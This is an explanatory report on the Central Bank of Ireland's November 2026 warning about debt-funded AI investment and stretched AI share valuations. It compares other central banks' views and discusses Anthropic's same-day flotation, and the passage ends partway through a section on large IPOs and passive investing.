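# The Central Bank of Ireland's November 2026 warning on AI shares

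## What did the Central Bank of Ireland warn of in November 2026?

On 19 November 2026 the Central Bank of Ireland warned in its twice-yearly Financial Stability Review that risks to the Irish financial system from the rest of the world had increased and remained high. The debt that companies are taking on to build artificial intelligence (AI) was at the top of its list. Shares in Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude AI models, began trading on the same day. The Irish Times, in *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats* (2026), reported that Ireland was particularly exposed because it relies heavily for tax revenue and jobs on Big Tech, the largest US technology companies, many of which have their European base in Ireland.

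According to The Dublin Channel's report *Central Bank warns global risks to Irish financial system are rising*, the Central Bank listed four pressure points in its press release: debt financing driven by AI, rising sovereign risk (the risk that governments will struggle to borrow or to repay), continuing geopolitical tension, and high cyber risk. Governor Gabriel Makhlouf gave the statement in the release, and Mark Cassidy, the bank's director of financial stability, spoke at the media briefing.

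### The Central Bank and its Review

Ireland uses the euro, so the European Central Bank in Frankfurt sets its interest rates. The Central Bank of Ireland takes part in those decisions through its Governor, but much of its work at home is supervising and regulating banks, insurers, investment funds and other financial firms, including deciding how cautious they have to be. On its page about the *Financial Stability Review*, the Central Bank describes its mission as keeping money and the financial system stable and making sure that finance serves consumers and the wider economy. Financial stability means that banks keep lending and payments go through even when something goes badly wrong.

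In each Review the Central Bank sets out the main risks, judges how well the financial system would withstand them, and explains what it will require of financial firms in response. It considers adverse outcomes, which need not be the most likely ones. For example, for the November 2025 Review, its staff assumed that geopolitical tension would escalate and estimated how many firms would fall into financial distress and how many households could no longer cover their debt payments. Makhlouf (2025) reported in *Opening remarks at Financial Stability Review press conference* that the numbers would be contained. The Central Bank publishes its forecasts of growth and inflation separately, in its Quarterly Bulletin. So when it writes that share prices could fall sharply, it means that a fall is plausible enough, and would do enough damage, to be worth preparing for, not that it is predicting one.

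### Shares, valuations, corrections and debt

A share is a small part of a company's ownership and gives its holder a claim on part of the profits. A company's valuation is the price of its shares relative to those profits, or to the profits investors expect. If a company earns €1 a year per share and each share costs €20, investors are paying twenty years' worth of present profits. At €60, they are paying sixty years' worth, which makes sense only if they expect profits to grow a great deal. AI shares are those whose price depends largely on expected profits from AI, such as shares in model developers, chip makers and cloud providers.

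A correction is a sharp fall in market prices after a long rise, and it can happen without any fall in profits. If investors in the €60 share expected slower growth and would pay only forty times profits, the price would drop by a third even if the company's profits stayed the same. A flotation, also called an initial public offering or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the share price changes with each day's trading.

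Companies can raise money by selling shares or by borrowing, and the difference matters throughout the November 2026 warning. Shareholders accept that they may lose their investment, but lenders expect repayment on fixed dates whatever the company's profits. If the company cannot pay, its lenders lose money, and perhaps so do those who lent to them. In November 2025, Cassidy said technology firms were increasingly turning to debt markets to pay for AI, which raised risks to financial stability that selling shares would not, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Disorderly correction' to AI-fuelled surge in US stocks could 'spill over'*.

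### The four pressure points

According to the Dublin Channel's account of the release, the Central Bank found that the world economy had kept growing, but that growth increasingly depended on investment in AI, which companies were funding largely with borrowed money. High valuations added to the risk, as did circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers invest in, lend to and buy from one another. If growth depends on borrowing to invest in AI, lenders who lost confidence could slow the world economy by refusing new loans, even before any share price fell.

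The Central Bank had a similar worry about governments. Interest rates on both short- and long-term government bonds had risen, which leaves governments less room to spend in response to the next shock. Investors who buy government bonds with borrowed money had also become more important in that market. They may have to sell quickly when prices fall, which pushes prices down further.

The Central Bank's concern about geopolitical tension was mainly about the conflict in the Middle East. Energy prices were the main driver of inflation in the euro area, and the Central Bank expected oil and gas prices to stay volatile into 2027. It also warned that rapid advances in AI models had made cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, and called for more work on this by individual firms and across the financial system.

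The Central Bank also warned that these risks might occur together, since one shock could set off others and make them worse. Makhlouf had described one such sequence six months earlier, in *Publication of the Financial Stability Review 2026:1* (2026). A marked slowdown in the world economy, together with tighter credit, could lead investors to reassess the price of risk in AI investment, private credit (lending by funds and other non-bank firms), or both. The two are linked because AI and software companies borrow from private lenders.

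AI shares were therefore one part of one of the four pressure points in the November Review. The day after publication, the Tuam Herald's *Central Bank warns global risks could threaten Ireland's financial resilience* (2026) covered the Review for readers in County Galway without mentioning AI shares or AI debt. It described AI only as something that speeds up cyberattacks and might disrupt the labour market. The Irish Times, which had a flotation to report on the same day, put the shares in its headline. Neither choice of emphasis misrepresents the release, but the two papers would have given their readers very different ideas of what worried the Central Bank.

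The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) of the same month raises the same concerns about AI companies: valuations that depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, growing debt, and circular financing that makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

### From tariffs to AI debt

The Central Bank had published three other Reviews since the middle of 2025, and it opened each of them with a different risk.

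In June 2025 the Central Bank warned that geopolitical tension, shifting trade policy and economic uncertainty had increased the risks to Ireland, according to the Irish Examiner's *Global trade and geopolitical tensions to hurt domestic demand* (2025). Makhlouf said that nobody yet knew where US tariffs and other countries' countermeasures would settle, which left markets open to sudden adjustments. He expected the short-run effects on Ireland to be uncertainty and weaker demand from abroad. The Irish Examiner's account did not mention AI shares.

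By November 2025 share prices had become the Central Bank's first concern. Its press release, *Stretched valuations in global markets and economic uncertainty are the main risks* (2025), named two main risks: stretched valuations in parts of the world's financial markets, and continuing uncertainty over trade and the economy. US technology and AI shares were driving stock markets to record levels. Investors were also asking for unusually little extra interest to lend to companies instead of governments, even though the economic outlook was highly uncertain. Makhlouf said that share prices could see a correction if the outlook for the AI companies worsened. He added that the change of mood could spread to other markets because investors all over the world hold US shares.

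The International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and members of the European Central Bank's governing council had warned about valuations in the month before, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns of risks to Ireland amid 'stretched' US tech valuations* (2025). The heads of the investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had predicted that shares could fall by 10 to 20 per cent. The Central Bank's press release included no such figure.

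Debt was already a concern then, though a smaller one. In slides for analysts, *FSR 2025 II analyst briefing* (2025), the Central Bank noted that AI companies were increasingly financing themselves with debt and that their creditors could suffer if things went wrong. Cassidy told reporters that the valuations of technology companies that make no profit had doubled since April. Unlike the Governor, he compared this to the dotcom bubble, the surge in internet shares that ended in a crash in 2000.

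In May 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East, the Central Bank numbered its risks this time in the summary of its *Financial Stability Review 2026 I* (2026). It put a global energy shock first, followed by high valuations at risk of adjustment, particularly in the AI sector, and then cyberattacks. Its warning about AI was nevertheless sharper than before. In its press release, *Global risks to Irish financial system have intensified* (2026), the Central Bank wrote that debt was funding an increasing amount of investment in AI and that any reassessment of the sector could have wider economic effects. Makhlouf called "circular deals" a further concern that morning, and said that a worse outlook for the world economy or disappointing earnings might cause a correction.

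Much of the November 2026 warning repeated these earlier statements. The Bank had listed high valuations and AI debt as risks for a year. In May it had raised circular financing, the danger of several risks striking together, and the role of AI in cyberattacks. The Governor's remark that nobody should take Ireland's resilience for granted was also half a year old. Holmes had reported it for the Press Association in *Global financial risks have intensified this year, Central Bank governor says*.

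In November the Central Bank placed a new emphasis on debt, naming it as the pressure point and high valuations as one of the things that made it more dangerous. In May it had described valuations as the risk and debt as something that made it worse. It had also referred then to an "increasing amount" of debt-funded investment, whereas in November it said companies were funding the investment largely by debt. The bank had previously cautioned that a reassessment of AI "could have wider economic effects". In November it described a world economy that relies on AI investment to keep growing, which is a specific reason why those effects might be large.

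AI debt's first place on the list suggests emphasis, and probably not much more. The Central Bank numbered its risks in May and called two risks the "main" ones in November 2025, but the four points of November 2026 were a plain list. The Bank did not say that AI debt was more dangerous than war or a cyberattack.

Another new element of Makhlouf's statement was his mention of AI disrupting the labour market as something that could test Ireland's resilience. This is nearly the opposite of the danger in the warning about shares, though the two are easy to confuse. AI shares would probably fall if the technology earned less than investors hope, while workers would be more likely to lose their jobs to it if it worked very well. Ireland could suffer from either, and conceivably from some of both, but evidence for one risk is not evidence for the other.

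### Two explanations of Ireland's exposure

All of these risks start abroad. The Central Bank explained why they matter more to Ireland than to other countries by pointing to the structure of the Irish economy, according to The Dublin Channel's report on the November release. Ireland is small and open, its financial sector is large, and multinationals (companies that operate in several countries, here usually the subsidiaries of US groups) account for a significant part of its activity. An open economy depends on foreign customers and supplies. Much of the financial sector consists of investment funds and other non-banks that do business internationally, so trouble in foreign markets reaches them quickly. This explanation applies to any global shock, so it would cover a jump in the price of gas as much as a fall in AI shares.

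The Irish Times gave a narrower explanation, which concerned AI shares in particular and rested on Big Tech's share of Irish tax revenue and employment. In an editorial the next day, The Irish Times (2026) called the exposure worrying and wrote of an "AI bubble". The Central Bank's release, as reported, used the milder phrase "high valuations". "Bubble" is a stronger claim because it implies that prices no longer reflect what the companies are worth.

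The Central Bank had made a similar but broader argument about tax and jobs before. In June 2025 Makhlouf said that any reduction in activity by US-owned multinationals could affect employment, tax revenue and investment. He named the pharmaceutical and information and communications technology sectors, and expected such effects to take a long time to appear. In November 2025 he said that a small number of highly globalised sectors drove output, employment and corporate tax revenue. In May 2026 the Central Bank said more bluntly that the government's budget surpluses depended on corporation tax, the tax companies pay on their profits, and that the budget would be in deficit without those receipts. The State was therefore exposed if the world economy weakened or if something happened to the multinationals.

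The Irish Times was therefore raising a familiar concern, but "highly globalised sectors" is a wider group than Big Tech. A drug maker in Cork also pays Irish corporation tax, and its profits have little to do with the price of AI shares. Makhlouf was speaking of multinationals doing less business or investing less in Ireland. He had not said that a fall in share prices would by itself reduce Irish tax revenue or jobs. If a technology company's shares halve in price but its profits hold steady, it owes the same corporation tax as before. Its tax would fall only if the trouble on the stock market reduced its profits or the amount of business it does in Ireland, and whether that would happen is a separate question from whether the shares are too expensive.

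The Irish Examiner, covering the November 2025 Review, reported that Irish households and the Irish economy depend less on financial markets than those of other countries do, because trade and foreign investment matter more. According to the same article, the Central Bank nevertheless warned that a "disorderly correction" in world share prices could spill over into the domestic economy through several channels. An Irish family is therefore less likely to lose its savings in a crash than to find that its employer or the government has less money to spend.

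### The reassuring half of the message

Makhlouf began his November 2026 statement by saying that Ireland's financial system had proved resilient in a difficult world. Households and businesses had healthy balance sheets, he said, meaning that what they owed compared well with what they owned. Most borrowers were keeping up with their loans, and loan performance was healthy by historical standards. He attributed this to strong economic growth, employment and financial reserves, but acknowledged that some groups were more vulnerable.

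The Central Bank had already described households, businesses and banks as a buffer against shocks in June 2025, and it repeated the judgement in every Review that followed. In November 2025 it added that, even in an adverse scenario, the domestic banks could absorb a severe economic shock and go on supporting the economy. This resilience is an important qualification to the warning, because a fall in share prices does far more harm when families and firms are already struggling with their debts, as many in Ireland were after the property crash of 2008.

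But the healthy loan figures show how borrowers are managing while they have work and the economy is growing. Employment is one of the supports that Makhlouf listed, and the Central Bank had said it would suffer if US multinationals did less in Ireland. Good loan performance therefore suggests that Ireland could withstand a shock, but it is weaker evidence of how borrowers would fare if that shock led to job losses. The Governor seems to have had a similar concern in mind when he added that rising energy and debt costs, along with any disruption of work by AI, could challenge the resilience he had just described. He also mentioned slower pressures, including a changing climate and an ageing population, and urged the country to use its present strength to invest in its future resilience.

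The Central Bank judged that risks had risen but did not tighten its rules. In each of the three earlier Reviews, it had held its main capital buffer, the extra loss-absorbing funds that it makes banks keep in good times, at 1.5 per cent. In November 2026 it again left its buffer policy unchanged, along with its limits on mortgage lending and its measures for non-banks.

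## Why might AI shares fall sharply?

Investors can change their minds within days about how much profit AI companies will make years from now. Share prices can therefore fall sharply long before anyone knows whether the original expectations were right.

### How expensive the shares are

A share's price-earnings ratio is its price divided by the company's annual profit per share, so a €30 share that earns €1 a year has a ratio of 30. Analysts use last year's profit or, for the "forward" ratio, their forecast for the coming year. Because a single year can be unusually good or bad, the Shiller ratio, proposed by the US economist Robert Shiller, divides the price by the average profit of the past ten years, after adjusting for inflation.

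In its slides for analysts on the May 2026 Review, the Central Bank of Ireland plotted the Shiller ratio of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. It concluded that share valuations were high by historical standards and appeared stretched. The US Federal Reserve reached a similar view in November 2026, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 was above its historical median. The extra return that investors could expect for taking the risk of holding shares instead of safe bonds was near the bottom of its historical range.

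However, the Federal Reserve also found that the forward ratio had fallen over the past year because analysts had raised their profit forecasts. If a share price rises by 20 per cent while forecasts rise by 30 per cent, the ratio drops by about 8 per cent and the share looks cheaper. It is cheaper only if the forecasts come true, and the European Central Bank says the forecasts for AI companies are very ambitious.

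The Shiller ratio errs in the other direction, because it averages in years when a fast-growing company was much smaller. If a company's profits grew by 25 per cent a year for a decade to reach €1 a share today, they averaged only about 45 cents a share over that decade. At a price of €30, its ordinary ratio is 30 and its Shiller ratio is 67. Real growth in the profits of large technology companies therefore probably explains some of the Shiller ratio's height in 2026.

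### How far a price can fall

A simplified example gives an idea of the size of fall that lower expectations can cause. Suppose a company earns €1 a share now and pays no dividends for ten years. By then investors expect it to be an ordinary mature company whose shares sell for 20 times profits. They want a return of 10 per cent a year while they wait. If they expect profits to grow at a yearly rate *g*, the most they should pay today is:

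20 × (1 + *g*)¹⁰ ÷ 1.10¹⁰

| Expected profit growth | Profit per share after ten years | Price today | Fall from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent a year | €9.31 | €72 | |
| 20 per cent a year | €6.19 | €48 | 34 per cent |
| 15 per cent a year | €4.05 | €31 | 57 per cent |

If investors cut their growth forecast from 25 to 20 per cent, they still expect the company to multiply its profits by six, but its share price falls by a third. Cutting a slow-growing company's forecast by the same proportion, from 5 to 4 per cent, would lower its share price by only 9 per cent. Shares with high expected growth can therefore fall sharply on news that would be good for almost any other company.

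Share prices can also fall because investors demand a higher return. When interest rates rise, safe bonds pay more, so investors want more from shares too. If they wanted 11 per cent instead of 10, the €72 share would be worth about €66, even with no change in expected profits. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* lists declines in asset prices among the possible effects of higher interest rates and inflation.

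By late 2026, major central banks had been raising interest rates in response to inflation, and markets expected more increases, according to the European Central Bank. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported that some US policymakers had floated an increase of half a percentage point for December.

Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, an article for the Swedish outlet Realtid, reports that the European Central Bank thought disappointing news about how quickly, and in what form, businesses adopt AI might lead investors to lower their forecasts. The bank also thought that profits could disappoint if finance became harder to get or if cheaper AI models challenged the current market leaders. With cheaper models available, the companies with the most expensive shares could earn less than expected even if people used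 AI as much as anyone had hoped, because customers might pay a competitor or pay very little.

AI shares, like government bonds, can fall further than the change in forecasts would justify when investors who bought with borrowed money have to sell. Colliander reports that the US hedge fund Situational Awareness came close to collapse in July 2026 after leveraged bets on AI went wrong, and that the assets it managed shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion. Its losses did not bring down the market, but they are a recent example of how quickly a fall in AI shares can force leveraged investors to sell.

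### From profits to debt

The companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. For years they could pay for their data centres mainly with cash from their existing businesses. By January 2026 their planned investment had outgrown this cash. In *Financing the AI boom*, written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which acts as a bank for central banks, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected companies to turn from cash flow to debt, with private credit playing a rapidly growing part.

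The hyperscalers first turned to bonds, which are loans divided up and sold to many investors, who can trade them afterwards. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in one day in October 2025, and investors placed orders for $125 billion, according to the business school publication IESE Insight. Oracle borrowed $18 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026. Alphabet raised $25 billion in November 2025 and later sold a bond due in 100 years. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (March 2026) described bond markets as the hyperscalers' main source of outside finance.

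Most hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after paying for investment, turned negative in 2026. By November they had issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the US market alone, rivalling financial companies as the largest issuers. These are European Central Bank figures reported by Colliander. The Federal Reserve's broader count includes every kind of company that borrows for advanced computing. That total had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023, according to 樊. Such borrowing made up about 31 per cent of the bonds issued in 2026 by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6 per cent three years before.

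Even this leaves out most of what the companies have promised to pay. In *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (2026), a box in the European Central Bank's November 2026 Review, Puga and five colleagues estimated that eight companies had more than $4 trillion in commitments outside their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities recorded on them. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the estimate in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The eight companies were Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic.

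A few days earlier, the Federal Reserve had used a different method and counted over $3 trillion in commitments at seven companies. Its total covered leases on buildings and equipment not yet in use, "take-or-pay" contracts (under which a customer pays whether or not it uses the service), and promises to make up the difference if an asset loses more value than expected. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the total with the same companies' recorded debt, which had grown more slowly. That debt exceeded $800 billion by mid-year, according to *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026).

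A company can build a data centre without recording all the debt, as Meta did with Hyperion in Louisiana. Meta set up a joint venture for the $27 billion project, and Blue Owl Capital, a manager of private investment funds, took 80 per cent of the venture, which sold bonds to pay for construction. In general, a hyperscaler signs a contract to use someone else's data centre, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. Puga and colleagues regard these commitments as "debt-like in economic terms", though US accounting rules do not require a company to record a lease as a liability until it starts using the asset.

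The trillions fall due over many years, and the companies will receive computing power in return, which they can sell, so the commitments differ from a loan of that size. But the companies have to pay even if nobody wants to buy the computing power. If earnings disappointed, the full debt would gradually appear on the companies' own balance sheets, according to the European Central Bank, and their credit ratings would suffer.

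Borrowing also makes shares riskier. Suppose a company owns data centres worth €100 billion and owes €40 billion on them, so its shares are worth €60 billion. If the data centres lose a fifth of their value, the company still owes €40 billion, so the shareholders bear the whole €20 billion loss. They lose a third of their money, compared with a fifth if the company had no debt.

The European Central Bank also found that many of the loans will outlast the useful economic life of much of the equipment they paid for, particularly advanced chips. A company may have to buy new chips while still paying for the old ones. Investors seem to have noticed this, as the extra interest that hyperscalers pay on their bonds has risen compared with that of other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds. The European Central Bank thinks the market may regard the ratings as too generous.

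### Circular financing

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that it would invest up to $10 billion. In the same agreement, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia's chips.

Money in this deal can travel in a circle. Nvidia pays Anthropic for shares, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft pays Nvidia for chips. Microsoft and Nvidia both report sales funded partly by their own investments. If they invested the maximum and Anthropic spent it all on the contract, they would have funded half of the $30 billion. Anthropic would need the rest from customers or other investors.

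The sales figures alone cannot show whether Anthropic would have bought $30 billion of computing without its suppliers' money. It might have bought just as much with money from elsewhere. The European Central Bank made this objection to circular deals in general. Such deals raise the expected revenue of both the chip maker and the cloud provider, because the demand these companies report depends partly on their own decisions to finance it.

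Financing a customer is a legitimate practice, and car makers do it routinely. The usual safeguard is that the buyer earns a salary from someone other than the car maker. The equivalent in AI is revenue from the businesses and consumers who use the models, which has to grow enough to replace the suppliers' money before that money runs out.

Chip makers have also taken on a less visible risk. When a smaller company borrows to buy chips, the lender often holds the chips as security, and the chip maker guarantees that they will keep a certain value, according to 樊's account of the Federal Reserve's report. If demand for AI computing fell, the chip maker would have to pay out on the guarantees while selling fewer new chips. The Federal Reserve concluded that such companies could be far more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

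Circular holdings also affect reported profits. Lichtenberg notes, citing the European Central Bank's footnotes, that Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and record the gain as "other income" when the value of those stakes rises. A higher price for Anthropic therefore increases their profits and lowers their price-earnings ratios, which makes their shares look cheaper. The effect would reverse if Anthropic's shares fell.

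### The danger of success

One risk is that AI earns less than investors hope. In May 2026 the Central Bank of Ireland identified a second, that AI might do so well that it harms companies in other industries. Its slides listed disruption to other sectors alongside AI companies' weak performance and growing debt.

The Central Bank showed that software shares had lagged behind both the wider technology sector and the S&P 500. Many software companies charge for each employee who uses a program, so they would lose income if AI agents did some of those employees' work. They would also lose income if customers could have AI write a program instead of paying for one. Falling software shares are therefore consistent with investors believing in AI, and are not evidence that the AI boom is failing.

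The two dangers partly offset each other for an investor who owns the whole market, because one group of shares can rise as the other falls. They offset each other much less for a lender, who gets back no more than the agreed sum when a borrower does well and may lose most of it when a borrower fails. A private credit fund with loans to both AI and software companies would lose on its AI loans if AI disappointed and on its software loans if AI succeeded.

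Both could go wrong together. If cheap models became nearly as good as the best ones, software companies would face strong competition from AI, and the companies that had borrowed to build the most expensive models could not charge enough to repay their debts. AI shares could then collapse even though the technology had succeeded.

### The case for high prices

There is good reason to think the shares are worth their price. The forward price-earnings ratio has fallen because analysts have raised their profit forecasts faster than investors have bid up prices. Buyers still seem to care about profits.

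The technology has also improved quickly. The Central Bank's May 2026 slides included a chart from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The chart showed the length of the tasks that AI agents complete successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need to do them. The trend had risen from a few minutes or less for older models to many hours. Studies of particular tasks consistently find that AI saves a large share of working time, often between 20 and 50 per cent, according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*. The BIS thought the gains could be even greater if AI became able to automate the creation of knowledge.

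The borrowers are also creditworthy. Most hyperscalers have credit ratings between A and AA, which are among the better grades, and so far they have had no trouble finding lenders. Lagarde (2026), the President of the European Central Bank, wrote to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that euro area investors had absorbed the companies' bonds smoothly and that the effects on other companies' borrowing had been small and temporary.

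In a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 Forum on Central Banking, the economist Torsten Slok (2026) pointed out that much of the lending comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which can wait many years for repayment. Earlier booms relied more on finance that is fragile in a downturn. Bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight, but a pension fund with obligations twenty years ahead has little reason to demand its money back from a data centre that will last as long. A sudden run on the lenders is therefore less likely than it was in 2008.

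These are serious arguments, but the late-2026 evidence weakens several of them. A company can report strong profits while its free cash flow is negative because accountants spread the cost of an investment over the years it is expected to last. If a company spends $30 billion on chips that it expects to last five years, it deducts $6 billion from its profit each year, although it has already spent all the cash. Early in a building boom, its profits therefore look better than its cash flow. The remaining cost reduces its later profits, whether or not the chips are earning money by then. Gains on stakes in other AI companies also make current profits look better.

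Slok's point about patient lenders applies more to data centre buildings than to the chips inside them. A building may last for twenty years, but the European Central Bank was concerned about chips that lose their value before the loan is due. Long loans prevent a sudden run, but lenders can still lose money. Lagarde was reassuring about the past, but she expected AI companies to issue substantially more debt over the coming years and described the effect on bond markets as uncertain.

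AI also does less for the economy as a whole than it can do for a single task. The BIS reported that estimates of its effect on economy-wide productivity growth tend to be below 1 per cent over a long horizon, because companies find it difficult to adopt the technology widely and fit it into their work. The BIS also saw room for larger gains, and recent progress makes these more plausible. But investors who pay for very rapid profit growth need the gains to arrive soon and to go to the companies whose shares they hold.

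### Where the central banks agree and differ

The European Central Bank, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have all warned that AI valuations are vulnerable and that the way companies finance AI could spread the damage. None has forecast a crash or given a date. According to the Greek news site Bankingnews, the Bank of England thought a sharp correction was possible if expectations of what AI can do became less optimistic, and expected the risks to grow if the planned debt-funded investment went ahead.

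The central banks differ mostly in emphasis. The Bank of England has stressed bank lending, both to AI companies and to the funds that finance them. The European Central Bank thinks euro area banks have little direct exposure and worries more about non-banks. The Federal Reserve has focused particularly on obligations that investors cannot easily see. Fed governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that these could magnify losses and make it harder to identify who bears them (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

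AI was also the risk that market contacts mentioned most often to the Federal Reserve. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of them named it in the survey for the Fed's November report. They may not all have been worried about share prices, since their answers covered cyberattacks and complicated financing as well as the possibility that slower AI earnings might drag down the whole stock market. The same contacts thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt would have the worst consequences.

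Official concern grew during the year. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to the economy and financial stability moderate, although they noted that share prices had moved far ahead of the pricing of debt. By November the European Central Bank, though it did not call AI a bubble, was comparing the rapid move to debt with both the dotcom bubble and the subprime bubble, the boom in US mortgages to borrowers with poor credit that ended in the 2008 crisis.

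### How far the dotcom comparison holds

Many internet companies in the dotcom bubble had never made a profit. Telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay cables for internet traffic, which came too late for many of them.

The AI boom more closely resembles the telecommunications side of the dotcom bubble. The Federal Reserve thought that investment in data centres might soon grow faster than telecommunications investment did in the 1990s. Both booms also involved a similar rise in borrowing and uncertainty about when paying customers would arrive. The European Central Bank saw another resemblance in the wave of large flotations, which Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) describes as a possible sign of late-cycle exuberance.

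The comparison with unprofitable internet companies is weaker. Hyperscalers have large, established businesses in advertising, software, cloud computing and online shopping, and until 2026 their cash flow limited how much they had to borrow. They could survive a disappointment that would have bankrupted a typical dotcom company. Developers that depend on outside money are more like the dotcom companies, and the circular deals link them to the hyperscalers.

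AI companies may be worse placed than the cable layers in one respect. Fibre stayed useful for decades, so companies that bought it cheaply after the crash could still carry traffic on it, but AI chips may be out of date within a few years. If demand for AI came five years late, the buildings and power connections would keep some of their value, but much of the most expensive equipment would need replacing before it had enough customers.

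## What did Anthropic's flotation have to do with the warning?

Anthropic's flotation had very little direct connection to the warning. As The Dublin Channel reported it, the Central Bank's press release of 19 November 2026 did not mention Anthropic or list flotations among the risks. The Irish Times combined two events from the same day in one headline. The two are indirectly connected because Anthropic is one of the companies whose finances worry central banks. The European Central Bank had also warned the day before that large flotations can carry risks.

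### The flotation

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, the document in which a company planning to sell shares to the public describes its business, its finances and the risks to both. The risks it listed included risks to humanity, which The Irish Times put in the headline of *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the newspaper's *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) had focused more on the size of the sale, reporting a plan to raise up to $100 billion and expressing concern that too many new shares were coming to market.

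Before a flotation, the company usually announces a price range, and its banks collect orders from investors. Anthropic's range was $70 to $78 a share. On 18 November the company set the price at $83 and increased the shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). That price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, second only to the $1.77 trillion at which SpaceX floated in June. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026).

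News organisations gave slightly different figures for the amount raised. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, put it at $81 billion, which is 980 million shares at $83 each. Oreskovic's figure was $79.4 billion, probably because it leaves out the banks' fees. Both figures exceed the $75 billion SpaceX raised. The banks also had an option to sell extra shares, which could bring the total to $92 billion. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares, so Anthropic could receive up to $118 billion.

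On 19 November the shares closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price, on a day when US share indices fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next morning they fell 10 per cent before the market opened (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall as fears over AI boom dominate*). That would put them at about $87, still a gain for people who had bought at the offer price but an overnight loss of a tenth for anyone who had bought at the first day's close.

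These swings look enormous when applied to the whole company. At $83 a share, a value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, of which Anthropic sold about 5 per cent to the public. The first day's rise made those shares worth about $14 billion more, but it added about $250 billion to the company's value on paper. A fairly small group of buyers and sellers set the price for everyone else's shares too.

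Some investors were wary of the flotation. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that Anthropic's opening valuation was too high, given how little anyone knew about the size of the market or how well the company could keep competitors out. The fund manager Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying at or just after the flotation, because better opportunities often come much later.

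Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion, most of which, according to Oreskovic, came from how it accounted for its convertible notes. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The right to exchange them becomes more valuable as the company does, and the company may have to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid no cash. The loss is therefore a poor guide to how the business is doing. But without a profit there is no price-earnings ratio, and the offer price valued Anthropic at about 34 years of revenue at the average pace of those nine months. The true multiple was lower because revenue was growing so fast, but investors were still paying mostly for profits that Anthropic had yet to make.

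### Two events on the same day

The Central Bank's half-yearly Review was due in November anyway, and its concerns about AI predated Anthropic's prospectus. Reporters may well have asked about the flotation at the briefing, since it was the biggest financial story of the day. The warning would probably have read much the same if Anthropic had waited until the spring to float.

The Central Bank was most concerned about debt, whereas Anthropic was selling shares. The more money the company raises this way, the less it needs to borrow.

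However, Anthropic was one of the eight companies whose off-balance-sheet commitments the European Central Bank had added up, and it will need money to meet its share. The $26 billion from strategic partners also resembles the circular financing that the Central Bank of Ireland criticised, because Google and Nvidia both earn money from the computing that Anthropic uses and both were now buying its shares. If Anthropic raised the full $118 billion, partners would supply about 22 per cent of it. Most of the money would come from investors with nothing to sell to the company, which makes this deal less circular than many earlier ones.

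Anthropic's share price also gives investors new information. Oreskovic called Anthropic the first company to float whose whole business is developing the most advanced AI models; Google and Meta also have search and social media, and SpaceX has rockets. Until 19 November, no such business had a public share price that investors could check each day. A steep fall in Anthropic's shares could now lead investors to reconsider the value of the companies that sell it chips and computing, even if those companies had reported no bad news.

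### How a large flotation affects other shares

One of the three special features in the European Central Bank's November 2026 Review is about large flotations. *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026) covers them together with new share issues in general and index funds.

An index fund holds the shares in a list, such as the S&P 500, in proportion to their value, without anyone at the fund judging whether they are cheap or expensive. This is called passive investing. *Passive investing and its impact on return co-movement, market concentration and liquidity* (Dieckelmann, Siciliano and Sowiński, 2024) explained that it aims to match the return of the whole market, and that investors had been moving towards it for a decade.

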